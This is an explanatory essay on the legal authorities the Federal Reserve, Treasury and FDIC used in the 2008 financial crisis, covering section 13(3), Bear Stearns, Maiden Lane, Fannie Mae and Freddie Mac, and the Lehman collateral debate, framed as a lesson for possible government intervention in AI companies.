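# Improvised emergency authority in the 2008 financial crisis, and what it implies for government intervention in AI companies

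## Emergency powers on the books before 2008

The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 was the worst in the United States since the Great Depression. Three public bodies led the response: the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the country's central bank; the Treasury, its finance ministry; and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and closes banks that fail. They lent hundreds of billions of dollars to firms that were not ordinary banks, guaranteed whole markets and bought shares in private companies. For much of this they relied on laws that Congress had written in 1932, 1934 and 1991 for other problems. Officials who want to act fast against an AI company whose model they consider dangerous, or to save one whose collapse would hurt others, may similarly have to rely on laws written for other purposes.

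The laws in force before 2008 matter because an agency needs a legal basis for everything it does. A private company may do whatever the law does not forbid, but "the government has the ability to do only what the law permits" (Alvarez, Baxter and Hoyt 2018, *The Legal Authorities Framing the Government's Response*). During the crisis, the three were the chief lawyers of the Fed's Board, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the Treasury, so they know the law in detail but are also defending their own advice.

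### How a firm can die in days

An investment bank trades securities and arranges deals for companies. It pays for most of what it owns with borrowed money, and much of that borrowing lasts a single night, so the firm needs lenders to agree to lend again every day. A common form of this borrowing is the repo, or repurchase agreement, in which the firm sells securities to a lender in the afternoon and promises to buy them back the next day for slightly more. The securities serve as collateral, which the lender may keep or sell if the firm does not pay.

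Suppose such a firm owns securities worth $100 billion and owes $96 billion, leaving $4 billion in equity, and a rumor spreads that it has lost money. A lender who renews its loan earns one more night's interest but risks being caught in a bankruptcy. In a run, even lenders who think the rumor is false have reason to refuse to renew, because they expect the others to refuse.

Suppose lenders withdraw $30 billion, and the firm has to raise the cash that day by selling securities. If buyers pay 95 cents on the dollar, the firm must sell about $31.6 billion of securities and loses $1.6 billion of its $4 billion in equity. It is still solvent, with $2.4 billion left. But the sale has set a market price of 95 cents for the $68.4 billion of similar securities it still holds. At that price it has lost another $3.4 billion, and it owes more than it owns.

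An illiquid firm lacks cash today, while an insolvent firm owes more than its assets are worth. Which of these describes this firm depends on whether 95 cents is what the securities will eventually pay or only what a frightened buyer offers that day, and nobody knows at the time. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, describes the problem in *Federal Reserve: Emergency Lending* (2020) as a "fog of war" because officials in 2008 had to judge solvency quickly, while all assets were losing value and no one could tell whether the fall was temporary. Even in hindsight it can be hard to tell, since a firm that returns to profit after a rescue may have been sound all along, or the rescue may have made it so.

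Ordinary banks are less exposed to runs because the FDIC insures deposits up to a limit ($100,000 for most of 2008), so depositors under the limit have little reason to pull their money out. Overnight lenders to investment banks had no such insurance.

### The lender of last resort and moral hazard

A lender of last resort is a central bank that lends in a panic, against good collateral, to firms that cannot borrow elsewhere. In the example, it would lend the missing $30 billion so the firm would not have to sell. Because a central bank creates the money it lends, it can hold collateral for years and wait for prices to recover, which a private lender with its own debts due each night cannot do.

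The loan cannot make the firm richer. If the securities are worth 95 cents, the firm stays insolvent and has a new creditor. Secured lending can even make a run worse, since the central bank takes the best collateral and leaves less for other creditors. Sastry (2018), in *The Political Origins of Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act*, cites studies of the 1930s that found that loans from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a government lender, raised the probability that a bank would fail, while government purchases of bank shares lowered it.

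People have long disagreed about how far the role of a lender of last resort extends beyond banks. Under the strict definition Sastry gives, it protects the money supply when depositors run on banks. Under looser definitions, it may also step in when the trouble starts in other markets. Thomas Baxter, later one of the three crisis lawyers, wrote with a colleague in 1999 that everybody agreed the function had something to do with liquidity and crises, but "beyond this point, all is controversy."

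The standing objection to emergency lending is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else is expected to bear the losses. A lender who expects the Fed to step in has less reason to check what the borrower owns, so the borrower can borrow more, more cheaply, and put less of its own money at risk. Renee Haltom and Jeffrey Lacker of the Richmond Fed argued in 2014, in a passage that the Heritage Foundation quotes, that the expectation of emergency lending can itself make crises more likely. Requiring good collateral and charging a high interest rate do not fully answer this objection, because the firm's creditors still gain from its survival. But refusing to lend can ruin firms and households that had no part in the risk-taking.

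### Section 13(3), condition by condition

The Fed consists of a seven-seat Board of Governors in Washington and twelve regional Reserve Banks, which make the loans. Its everyday lending, under section 10B of the Federal Reserve Act, goes only to banks and other institutions that take deposits. Section 13(3) of the same act allows emergency loans to borrowers that are not banks. The version on the Fed's website in August 2008 is one paragraph long.

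The clause's opening words limit the power to "unusual and exigent circumstances", a phrase Congress had never defined. Alvarez and colleagues read it as describing the economy as a whole rather than the particular borrower, and note that President Hoover declared the condition met within days of signing the clause. On that reading, the condition does not distinguish between applicants during a general crisis.

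Approval also requires the votes of "not less than five members" of the Board. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress added an exception. If fewer than five members are in office or can be reached, those available may act unanimously, provided they find that the matter cannot wait.

The Board may then authorize a Reserve Bank to "discount" notes for "any individual, partnership, or corporation". To discount a note is to buy a promise of future payment for a little less than its face value, which is economically a loan. Alvarez and colleagues say the Fed had long seen no legal difference, for this clause, between discounting and lending on the borrower's own promise to pay. But according to Sastry, the Board's 1932 minutes show that members found it "not clear" that they could lend directly, and they settled on a narrower rule for the time being.

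The Reserve Bank must also "obtain evidence" that the borrower cannot get adequate credit from other banking institutions. Congress did not specify how much evidence is required, and a firm in the middle of a run can usually provide ample evidence.

Most of the later argument concerns the remaining condition, that the loan be "indorsed or otherwise secured to the satisfaction of the Federal Reserve bank". An endorsement is a third party's promise to pay if the borrower does not; without one, the loan needs collateral. The clause sets no amount of collateral and leaves that judgment to the lending Reserve Bank. The Fed's lawyers nonetheless held that there was a minimum. Scott Alvarez told the commission that investigated the crisis that "you have to be pretty sure you will be repaid" (Ball 2018, *The Legal Criteria for Fed Assistance*). Alvarez and his co-authors argue from the law's purpose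 that Congress gave the Fed a power to extend credit, and that money handed over without a reasonable expectation of full repayment is partly a gift.

This is a sound argument against knowingly making a bad loan, but it settles much less about a doubtful one. Alvarez and colleagues mention that an earlier proposal, for a different lender, required loans to be "fully and adequately" secured, and that section 13(3) does not contain those words. A Reserve Bank thus had to form an honest belief about what collateral would fetch at a time when, as in the 95-cent example, honest people could disagree by billions. Section 13(3)'s wording could support a loan to one firm and a refusal to another whose books looked much the same.

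The 2008 text did not require borrowers to be solvent, so a Reserve Bank could in principle lend to an insolvent firm that had enough good collateral. It also set no cap on the amount and no fixed deadline for repayment, and it gave the Treasury no veto. The Board could have written regulations but had never done so, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress did not tighten the clause until 2010.

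### From a typewriter maker to Wall Street

Section 13(3) was itself written in haste. In the summer of 1932 Congress was about to let the Reconstruction Finance Corporation lend to almost anyone. Charles Hamlin, a member of the Fed's Board, disliked the prospect of a rival with such powers. On July 9 he telephoned Senator Carter Glass and proposed giving the power to the Fed instead. Wheelock's *Emergency Lending to Nonbank Borrowers* quotes a letter in which Hamlin told Glass he firmly believed, "but cannot prove", that many merchants with satisfactory collateral could not get credit. Two days later Glass attached the clause to a small road-spending bill. Hamlin had not consulted his colleagues on the Board, and Sastry found that all of them recorded "strong disapproval" of the procedure. Hoover rejected the proposal on July 12 but accepted it the next day, and no surviving record explains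 why. The Senate had limited the power to two years, but Glass removed the limit in the final negotiations with the House. Hoover signed the bill on July 21.

Sastry concludes from this history that Congress meant the Fed to lend to individuals and ordinary businesses, not to rescue financial firms. The Board at the time read the clause the same way and ruled that "corporations" did not include banks. One member, Adolph Miller, urged that there be "no assumption of authority and responsibilities not clearly conveyed" by the clause, unless it could not work otherwise. In March 1933, with banks shut across the country, President Roosevelt's secretary asked the Board to reconsider so that it could help banks outside the Federal Reserve System. The Board declined. A senator had already introduced a bill to grant the power explicitly, which became law ten days after its introduction.

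The Fed hardly used the clause. From 1932 to 1936 the Reserve Banks made 123 loans totaling about $1.5 million. The largest, $300,000, went to a typewriter manufacturer, and a vegetable grower received $250,000. Wheelock attributes the small total to the interest rate, which was higher than member banks paid, and to later laws that let the Fed lend to businesses on easier terms.

The power grew anyway, partly through Congress and partly through reinterpretation:

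- In 1935, according to Alvarez and colleagues, Congress changed "indorsed and otherwise secured" to "indorsed or otherwise secured", so that collateral alone would do.
- In 1966, and again in 1969, the Board opened the clause to savings banks and other deposit-takers outside the system. This reversed its Depression-era reading, though no relevant word of the text had changed. Nobody borrowed.
- In 1991 Congress removed the rule that borrowers could bring only the kinds of paper that banks could discount, which had mostly meant short-term notes from trade, industry and farming.

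The 1991 change mattered most for 2008. Senator Chris Dodd, who proposed it, had the 1987 stock market crash in mind and wanted the Fed to be able to make "fully secured loans to securities firms". Congress therefore did intend in 1991 to let the Fed lend to Wall Street, and critics who say it never did are right only about 1932. Dodd's words "fully secured" also support the Fed lawyers' strict view of collateral better than the text of the statute does. Hardly anyone expected the Fed to use this power. In a 1994 article that Sastry cites, a Fed economist wrote of "those extremely unlikely circumstances" in which the Fed might invoke the clause. The Fed made no loans to nonbanks under the clause between 1936 and 2008.

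### The Treasury's dollar fund and the FDIC's exception

Congress created the Exchange Stabilization Fund (ESF) in the Gold Reserve Act of January 1934 to steady the value of the dollar against gold and foreign currencies. The government financed it with the profit from raising the official price of gold, as Federal Reserve History explains in *Gold Reserve Act of 1934*. The fund started with $2 billion, and $1.8 billion of that went toward the American subscription to the International Monetary Fund after the Second World War, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020).

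The legal design of the Exchange Stabilization Fund (ESF) outlasted its original purpose. The Treasury Secretary has sole control of the fund, subject to the President's approval. Its spending doesn't depend on annual budget votes in Congress, and Congress set no overall limit on its size, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund and COVID-19*. When fixed exchange rates ended in the 1970s, Congress removed the fund's original aim and let the Secretary deal in "gold, foreign exchange, and other instruments of credit and securities", consistent with the country's obligations on orderly exchange rates. Schwartz (1996), in *From Obscurity to Notoriety*, dates the fund's public fame to January 1995, when the Treasury used it to lend Mexico $20 billion. By the 2008 crisis it held about $50 billion. The loan to Mexico was plainly connected with exchange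 rates because the country's currency was collapsing, but the guarantee of American money market funds, for which the Treasury used the ESF in September 2008, was much less directly connected.

The FDIC's systemic risk exception dates from the same 1991 act that widened section 13(3). The act requires the FDIC, when it takes over a failed bank, to choose the method that costs the insurance fund least. Depositors above the insured limit and other creditors may then take losses, which gives them a reason to watch what their bank is doing. The exception lets the FDIC exceed its normal limits on aid when a bank failure would endanger the financial system. Congress made it hard to invoke. Section 13(3) required no agreement from anyone outside the Fed, but the exception requires written recommendations from at least two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Fed's. According to the Congressional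 Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2024), the Treasury Secretary, after consulting the President, must also find that the cheapest method would have "serious adverse effects on economic conditions or financial stability" and that other action would avoid or soften those effects.

### No procedure for a failing nonbank

The FDIC could use its powers only when the failing firm was an insured bank. It could then protect insured depositors, sell the bank or run it for a while, and decide in an orderly way who bore the losses. No federal agency could do any of this for an investment bank such as Bear Stearns or Lehman Brothers, or for the parent company of an insurance group such as AIG. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversaw the investment banks, could halt trading on the stock exchanges but had no money to lend. Alvarez and colleagues add that no agency could buy bad assets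 or put capital into a firm, as governments in Britain, Switzerland and France could. The Fed also could not lend to a healthy bank and have it pass a large sum to a troubled sister company, because another section of the Federal Reserve Act restricts such transfers.

When a large nonbank began to fail, officials could look for a private buyer, arrange a secured loan under section 13(3), or let the firm go into bankruptcy. A buyer has to examine the books and may need its shareholders' consent, while the run on the firm continues by the hour. Bankruptcy takes months or years, and Fed officials argued that a large financial firm's bankruptcy would spread panic to other firms. They had an interest in that argument because it justified their loans, but the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, also saw a gap. It wrote after the crisis that a credible procedure for winding down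 such firms could force those who dealt with them to face the costs of their decisions. Until October 2008, the only public money available to a failing nonbank was a loan from the Fed, and the firm needed enough remaining collateral to secure it.

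## Bear Stearns and the mortgage companies, March to early September 2008

Bear Stearns was the smallest of Wall Street's five big investment banks. At the end of February 2008 it had about $399 billion of assets, including a large portfolio of mortgage-related securities, and it relied heavily on repos to pay for them. On the evening of Thursday, March 13, Securities and Exchange Commission staff told other officials on a conference call that Bear did not have the funds to meet its obligations, according to Senate testimony three weeks later by Timothy Geithner, then president of the New York Fed. Bear expected many of its repo lenders to refuse to renew on Friday morning. It told the Fed that without a loan it would probably file for bankruptcy that day.

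The speed of the run surprised people who knew the repo market. Repo lenders hold securities worth more than the cash they lend, and investment banks had assumed that this protection would keep lenders from leaving in a crisis. Ball (2016), in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, says the reasons they left are still not entirely clear. Fed officials feared that if Bear defaulted, lenders would pull back from every firm that financed itself through repo.

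### A loan for the weekend

On Friday, March 14, the New York Fed lent $12.9 billion to JPMorgan Chase Bank, which lent the money on to Bear. JPMorgan took $13.8 billion of Bear's securities as collateral and pledged the same securities to the Fed. The Fed's loan was non-recourse, so if Bear failed and the securities fell short, the Fed could not collect the difference from JPMorgan. These figures come from the Federal Reserve's *Report Pursuant to Section 129 of the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act*, which Congress required that autumn.

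Formally, this was a loan to a bank, which the Fed can make without emergency power. But Bear owned all of the collateral and JPMorgan bore none of the risk. The Board therefore concluded, according to Alvarez and colleagues, that the loan was "in principle to Bear Stearns" and that it had to invoke section 13(3). The Fed's lawyers made their own task harder by judging the transaction by its substance rather than its form.

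Section 13(3) required five votes. The Board had two vacancies, and one of its five members was on his way back from Helsinki and could not be reached. The other four approved the loan under an exception Congress added after September 11, 2001.

The Board had authorized credit for up to 28 days, but by Friday evening officials had told Bear's chief executive to find a buyer before markets opened on Monday, according to a New Bagehot Project case study, *Ad-Hoc Emergency Liquidity*. The loan had not stopped the run. Lenders and trading partners had kept leaving all day, and some commentators blame the loan for failing to reassure them. News of it confirmed that Bear had run out of private funding, and its terms did not guarantee that the firm would still exist in a month. Bear repaid the loan on Monday morning with nearly $4 million in interest.

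### Maiden Lane and the order of losses

By Sunday, March 16, JPMorgan was the only credible bidder. It offered $2 a share, later raised to $10, and guaranteed Bear's trading obligations while the merger went through. But it would not buy the firm if it also had to fund about $30 billion of Bear's less liquid assets, mostly mortgage-related. The Board, this time with five votes and the support of Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson, agreed that the New York Fed would finance them.

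It did so through a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company created for one transaction, here to borrow from the Fed and buy assets the Fed could not buy itself. The company was Maiden Lane LLC. The terms, which the two sides settled over the following week, worked like this:

1. Maiden Lane would buy the assets at the values Bear itself had put on them on March 14. Mortgages could be no more than 30 days overdue, and securities needed an investment-grade rating or the backing of a federal agency.
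2. The New York Fed would lend Maiden Lane most of the price for ten years, and JPMorgan would lend the rest.
3. BlackRock, an asset manager, would look after the assets for the Fed and sell them gradually.
4. The proceeds would go first to the Fed's principal and interest, then to JPMorgan's. Anything left over would belong to the Fed.

When the deal closed on June 26, the amounts differed slightly from the round numbers announced in March, because a review of the portfolio had changed some values. The New York Fed (2008) lent $28.82 billion and JPMorgan lent $1.15 billion, which together paid for $29.97 billion of assets.

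JPMorgan's loan stood behind the Fed's, so JPMorgan bore the first losses. Its $1.15 billion was 3.8% of the purchase price, and any fall beyond that would cost the Fed money. Leaving interest aside, the losses would have fallen as follows:

| Change in value of the assets | Proceeds | JPMorgan loses | The Fed loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up 5% | $31.47 billion | nothing | nothing; it keeps a surplus of $1.50 billion |
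| Down 3.8% | $28.82 billion | $1.15 billion | nothing |
| Down 10% | $26.97 billion | $1.15 billion | $1.85 billion |
| Down 20% | $23.98 billion | $1.15 billion | $4.84 billion |

The cushion on the Maiden Lane loan was thin for a ten-year loan against mortgage assets while house prices were falling. The collateral was worth about 4% more than the loan, at prices set by the seller. On Friday the Fed had wanted a margin of about 7% on a loan it expected to last days.

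### A secured loan or a purchase?

Section 13(3) let a Reserve Bank lend but did not mention buying mortgages, so the legality of Maiden Lane depends on whether the transaction was really a loan.

The Fed's case begins with the documents, which made Maiden Lane a separate company that owed a fixed principal with interest by a fixed date and pledged everything it owned. The lawyers held that a section 13(3) loan needs a reasonable expectation of full repayment. According to the Federal Reserve's companion report on this loan, the Board expected full repayment partly because JPMorgan would absorb the first losses and professionals would manage the assets. "Perhaps most importantly", the Fed could wait to sell until the panic had passed. Alvarez and colleagues also give practical reasons for using a separate company. If the assets had stayed with JPMorgan, the bank and the Fed could have quarreled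 over their value and when to sell them. Maiden Lane also had audited accounts, and the Fed published weekly figures on the company's holdings. The lawyers based the power to set up such a company on the Reserve Banks' "incidental powers", the authority to do what their main tasks require.

The money flows look much more like a purchase. An ordinary lender gets back only its principal and interest, however well the borrower does. The Fed would keep any surplus on the assets and bear every loss beyond the first 3.8%, which is close to an owner's position. The borrower, Maiden Lane, had no business apart from holding the assets, and the Fed controlled it. The New York Fed put Maiden Lane's assets and debts on its own balance sheet because accounting rules treated the New York Fed as the company's main beneficiary. By late March the Congressional Research Service (2008) was introducing the Fed's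 plan for the assets with the words "Although called a loan".

The Board had also treated Friday's loan differently, looking past the intermediary bank to ask who really got the credit. If it had looked past Maiden Lane in the same way, it would have seen Bear handing over $30 billion of assets and the Fed supplying nearly all of the cash. The Fed did look past Maiden Lane when that helped its case. In its report, the Fed cited Bear's failure to finance the assets as evidence that private credit was unavailable, although the borrower was Maiden Lane.

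The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, finds "no apparent legal authority" for Maiden Lane in the Federal Reserve Act and sees it as an example of a central bank ignoring its own limits. The law professor Eric Posner also argues, in *What Legal Authority Does the Fed Need During a Financial Crisis?*, that the Fed, the Treasury and the FDIC repeatedly acted without authority during the crisis, but he wants Congress to give them more power. The Congressional Research Service observes only that the statute seemed to limit the Fed to lending, and that SPVs made asset purchases possible anyway.

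No court has decided the matter. Alvarez and colleagues say that the AIG rescue was the only one of these transactions to produce a legal challenge. The Fed's argument is stronger on the wording of the law, since Congress had not said that a borrower must have a business of its own or that a lender may not share in gains. It is weaker on the expectation of repayment. A central bank benefits from being able to wait, but an official who is allowed to value collateral at what it might bring in several years can call many loans "secured". The New York Fed announced in June 2012 that Maiden Lane had repaid it in full, with interest. The March 2008 forecast of repayment was right, which is some evidence that it was reasonable, but by 2012 the government had spent four years supporting the mortgage market.

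### "The very edge"

On April 8, three weeks after the rescue, Paul Volcker (2008), who had chaired the Fed from 1979 to 1987, told the Economic Club of New York that the Fed's response had gone "to the very edge of its lawful and implied powers". He did not say that it had broken the law. He objected that the deal seemed to be "in substance a direct transfer" of doubtful mortgage securities to the central bank, which strained the old rule of lending only against good collateral.

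Volcker compared the situation to New York City's crisis of 1975. He was then the new president of the New York Fed, which refused calls to use the same dormant lending power to save the city. The city declared a moratorium on its short-term debt, and after a bitter political debate the federal government provided limited help on strict conditions. Volcker plainly preferred that order of events. But the city could suspend payments and keep operating while politicians argued, whereas an investment bank cannot survive once it stops paying its lenders. Officials learned of Bear's position on Thursday night and had to decide by Friday morning.

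He also warned that markets would "surely" read the loans to investment banks as an implied promise of similar help in the next crisis, and he doubted that the Fed could present Bear as a single exception. If the Fed was going to protect such firms, it would also have to supervise them before they got into trouble.

### A standing facility for investment banks

The Fed had already gone beyond a single exception. At the March 16 meeting where it approved the Maiden Lane loan, the Board also created the Primary Dealer Credit Facility (PDCF). Primary dealers are the securities firms that trade government bonds directly with the Fed, and they included the big investment banks. Through the PDCF they could borrow overnight from the New York Fed against collateral, much as ordinary banks had always done. The Congressional Research Service called it "a major departure from past policy", because firms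 outside the Federal Reserve System had never been able to borrow directly and routinely.

Earlier that week the Fed had announced another program, under which dealers could swap less liquid securities for Treasury bonds, but it would not open for weeks, which was too slow once Bear collapsed. According to the Board's minutes, quoted in Swanson's *Fed Minutes Says Bear Stearns Actions, Primary Lending Facility Necessary*, the markets where dealers raised money were impaired and the dealers "might have difficulty obtaining necessary financing" elsewhere. The members also discussed whether six months would be long enough.

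The PDCF was much easier to defend in law than Maiden Lane because it made short-term loans to a whole class of firms and did not take over a pool of assets. It came too late for Bear, a primary dealer that agreed to sell itself on the day the Board approved the facility. The other investment banks could now borrow from it if their repo lenders withdrew, up to the amount their eligible collateral would support. In September the Board widened the range of eligible collateral, on terms that became central to the dispute over Lehman.

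### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

In his April speech Volcker had also asked why the Fed was carrying so much of the mortgage market when Congress had created other institutions for that purpose. He mainly meant Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies with private shareholders and federal charters. They bought home loans from lenders, then either held them or packaged them into securities and guaranteed the payments. Together they owned or guaranteed about $5 trillion of mortgages. Investors lent to them at low interest rates because they assumed the government would stand behind the debt, though no law required it to. If the objection to using the companies was the budget cost of openly supporting them, Volcker said, having the Fed take on mortgages only hid that cost.

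By July investors doubted that the two companies had enough capital to cover their losses, and their share prices collapsed. On July 13 Paulson announced that he would ask Congress for new powers, and President Bush signed the Housing and Economic Recovery Act on July 30. The act created a new regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which could place either company in conservatorship, taking control of the business and running it while preserving its assets. It also let the Treasury buy the companies' debt and shares, in any amount the Secretary chose, until the end of 2009.

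Paulson hoped never to use the money. He told senators that if people know you have a bazooka, you may not have to take it out. His reasoning resembles the case for deposit insurance, which seldom has to pay out when everybody believes it will. It worked poorly here because the act could reassure bondholders but gave shareholders good reason to sell. The Treasury might now put in capital on terms that left existing shareholders with very little. Falling share prices then made it harder for the companies to raise private capital, which they needed most.

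On September 6 the boards of both companies consented to conservatorship, knowing that the regulator was prepared to act without them. The act protected directors from shareholder suits for agreeing. The government announced the takeover the next day. The Treasury promised each company up to $100 billion to keep its assets from falling below its debts. In return it received senior preferred shares, which paid dividends before any other shares did, and warrants to buy 79.9% of each company's common stock at a nominal price.

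The usual explanation for the 79.9% figure is accounting. An owner with 80% or more of a company may have to count the company's debts as its own, and the government did not want trillions of dollars of mortgage obligations on its books. At 79.9%, it could claim most of any recovery while the companies stayed formally private. The government used the same percentage nine days later in the rescue of AIG.

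In the Bear Stearns rescue, the Fed received no warrants in Bear or JPMorgan, only a claim on Maiden Lane's surplus. The Treasury could ask for far more from Fannie and Freddie because Congress had expressly allowed it to buy shares. The July act was passed in a hurry and authorized an open-ended sum, so it is a poor model of careful legislation, but Congress did vote on the power before anyone used it. The act took 17 days from the request, a delay that was possible only because the mortgage companies could still borrow in the meantime.

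### What lenders could expect by September

Both rescues fully protected lenders, but shareholders lost nearly everything. Anyone who lent to a large financial firm that summer could reasonably conclude that the government would protect creditors if the firm was important enough. Volcker had predicted this implied promise, and it clearly created moral hazard.

Yet lenders did not act as if they fully expected a rescue. After March, many commentators named Lehman Brothers as the next firm in danger, and Ball describes how fear about the firm grew over the summer as it lost money on real estate. Even a lender who thought a rescue was likely had little to lose by withdrawing its money.

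Fed staff studied Lehman's liquidity from March until the weekend it failed and considered, among other options, PDCF loans to replace lost repos. But the July act covered only the mortgage companies and the Federal Home Loan Banks. The government could still offer an investment bank only a secured loan, and Bear's rescue had also needed a buyer willing to guarantee the firm's trades from the first day.

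## Lehman Brothers: could the Federal Reserve have lent?

Lehman Brothers, the fourth-largest American investment bank, lost almost all of its usable cash in three days. On Tuesday, September 9, 2008, the Korea Development Bank ended investment talks with the firm, and on Wednesday Lehman announced a quarterly loss of $3.9 billion. Repo lenders withdrew, and JPMorgan Chase, which handled Lehman's repo payments, demanded more collateral. Ball calculates that Lehman had $22 billion of usable cash on Tuesday and $1.4 billion on Friday. Its advisers at Lazard expected lenders to refuse to renew another $16 billion of repos on Monday. Lehman needed a buyer or a loan from the Fed before Monday.

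### A buyer without a guarantee

Paulson traveled to New York on Friday, September 12, and took charge of the negotiations, although the law gave the Treasury Secretary no say over the Fed's loans. Two banks had shown interest in Lehman. Bank of America doubted the value of much of Lehman's assets, and over the weekend it agreed to buy another investment bank, Merrill Lynch, instead. Barclays, a British bank, wanted Lehman but not its commercial real estate or its stakes in private companies.

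When JPMorgan made a similar demand in March, the Fed financed the assets that JPMorgan did not want. This time Paulson and Geithner summoned the heads of twelve financial firms to the New York Fed, told them that the Fed would put in no money, and asked them to finance the unwanted assets. By Saturday evening they had a tentative deal in which Barclays would pay $3 billion for nearly all of Lehman and the Wall Street firms would finance the $40 billion of assets that Barclays had rejected.

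The deal failed by 11 a.m. on Sunday, New York time, over a guarantee. The New York Fed wanted Barclays to guarantee all of Lehman's obligations immediately, as JPMorgan had done for Bear Stearns, so that Lehman's trading partners would keep trading with it on Monday. British law required Barclays' shareholders to vote on such a guarantee, and a vote would take 30 to 60 days to arrange. Britain's Financial Services Authority refused to waive the rule. Paulson called the British finance minister, Alistair Darling, but they could not agree.

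People often blame British regulators for the failure of the Barclays deal, but the New York Fed also refused to drop its condition. Ball argues that a Fed loan could have kept Lehman open until Barclays' shareholders voted. Fed officials reply that the run would have continued in the meantime, leaving the Fed as the only lender.

### Bankruptcy for the parent, loans for the subsidiary

On Sunday afternoon Thomas Baxter, the New York Fed's chief lawyer, told Lehman's executives that the firm had to go into bankruptcy and should file by midnight. The Fed has no power to order a company into bankruptcy, but it controlled the only cash available and decided which parts of Lehman could borrow.

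Lehman was a parent company with many subsidiaries, including two broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers and for themselves, in New York and London. The London unit expected to be $4.5 billion short of cash on Monday morning, and under British law its directors risked criminal prosecution if they kept it running without enough. Lehman asked the Fed to let the London unit borrow from the Primary Dealer Credit Facility (PDCF), and the Fed refused. Because the parent had guaranteed many of the London unit's debts, the refusal pushed the parent into default as well.

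Lehman's directors met that evening. Baxter and the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission telephoned during the meeting and urged them to decide quickly. One director proposed calling the government's bluff and opening on Monday anyway. The board concluded that this would cause chaos, and the parent filed for bankruptcy at 1:45 a.m. on September 15.

The Fed did lend to Lehman's New York broker-dealer, which had $87 billion of overnight repos. On Monday morning, JPMorgan would have to repay the repo lenders with its own money, then find new lenders by nightfall. It would not do this unless the Fed agreed to take whatever the private lenders refused. On Sunday evening, the Fed widened the PDCF's eligible collateral to match what repo lenders normally accepted, adding shares, whole loans and bonds with low credit ratings.

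Lehman's broker-dealer could use the wider facility only on special terms. According to the Yale New Bagehot Project's *United States*, a case study of these loans, they differed from other borrowers' terms in two ways:

- The unit could pledge only securities that it already held as repo collateral at JPMorgan on Friday, September 12. This rule, the "Friday criterion", kept the rest of Lehman from moving assets into the broker-dealer and borrowing against them.
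- The Fed applied a haircut of 20% to collateral other than government securities. A haircut is the part of the collateral's value that the lender will not lend against. Comparable firms faced about 6.7%, so $100 of bonds raised $80 for Lehman's unit and about $93 for a competitor.

The broker-dealer borrowed $28 billion on Monday and about $20 billion on each of the next two days. New York Fed officials grew uneasy about their exposure and pressed Barclays, which had agreed to buy most of the broker-dealer, to take over the financing. Barclays did so on September 18, partly with money it borrowed from the PDCF.

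Baxter defended the Friday criterion as protection against the parent's creditors. If the parent had moved securities into the broker-dealer just before filing, those creditors could have sued to get them back, and the Fed might have lost its collateral. This precaution is sensible once a parent is going bankrupt, but it cannot explain why the parent had to go bankrupt, because without a filing there would have been no bankruptcy creditors to bring such a suit.

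### What the officials said, and when

Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, first explained the decision to Congress on September 23, eight days after the filing. He said the Fed and the Treasury had "declined to commit public funds" because Lehman's troubles were well known and investors had had time to protect themselves. He did not mention collateral or legal limits.

Bernanke first gave the legal explanation in a speech on October 7, 2008. He said Lehman could not offer enough collateral to give reasonable assurance of repayment, so the Fed could not lawfully lend. In 2010 he told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up to investigate the crisis, that saving Lehman would have meant "breaking the law". He also said he regretted not being more straightforward in September, because his first account had left the mistaken impression that the Fed could have done something.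 Geithner has defended the decision in similar terms. Moran, in *The Federal Reserve and the Decision to Let Lehman Brothers Fail*, counts Paulson among those who still give the legal explanation.

The legal explanation could be true even though it came second. In late September two other investment banks were fighting runs, which gave a central banker good reason not to announce that the law might stop him from helping. But the explanation still needs other evidence, such as an estimate of Lehman's collateral made at the time. The commission asked Bernanke in writing for the dollar amount by which the collateral had fallen short, and according to Ball, he did not give one. When the commission's members pressed Baxter, he answered that the Fed had never seriously considered a loan to the parent. Officials had decided before the weekend that Lehman must either find a buyer or file for bankruptcy.

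### Ball's collateral test

Ball, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, set out to calculate the missing number from Lehman's accounts, the commission's documents and a report of more than 2,000 pages by Anton Valukas, the examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court.

People usually assume that a firm has enough collateral for any loan it needs if it is solvent. Ball points out that a weaker condition is enough. Lehman owed $115 billion in long-term unsecured bonds that would not come due for at least a year. Holders of those bonds could not demand cash in a run, so Lehman would never need to borrow money to repay them during that year. The Fed would be covered if

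assets > liabilities − long-term debt,

which is the same as saying that net worth plus long-term debt is greater than zero.

Suppose the worst possible run. Every lender who can leave does so, every customer withdraws and Lehman cannot sell a single asset. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Lehman reported $572 billion of liabilities at the end of August. Without the $115 billion of long-term debt, that leaves $457 billion, the most it could need in cash.
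2. It reported $600 billion of assets. Ball subtracts $30 billion for inflated values, which leaves $570 billion.
3. Much of this already served as collateral for other lenders. As the Fed's loan paid them off, they would release it, and Lehman could pledge it to the Fed.
4. The Fed would have lent $457 billion against $570 billion of collateral. The surplus is $113 billion, or about 25% of the loan.

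Lehman passes by this measure even though step 2 leaves it slightly insolvent, with $570 billion of assets and $572 billion of debts. Its bondholders protect the Fed because they would bear losses first.

Ball also gives a more likely estimate of how much Lehman would have needed to borrow. He assumes that from September 15 it could renew only the repos backed by government securities. Its other repos were backed by about $80 billion of collateral, roughly 90% of which secured repos due within four weeks. Lehman had been raising about $66 billion in cash against that $72 billion of collateral, after an average haircut of 8%. Ball adds $6 billion of unsecured debt coming due, $9 billion of collateral demands from trading partners and $8 billion of lending commitments, for a total of $89 billion. Lehman had about $1 billion in hand, so it would have needed $88 billion from the Fed.

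Ball, however, finds that Lehman owned at least $131 billion of assets that the PDCF accepted after Sunday's change. Even with the harsh 20% haircut, those assets would have supported a loan of about $105 billion. The facility already existed, so the Board would not have needed to approve a new emergency loan. Morgan Stanley, one of the two surviving large investment banks, soon borrowed more than that from the PDCF and a companion program, with its debt peaking at $107 billion on September 29.

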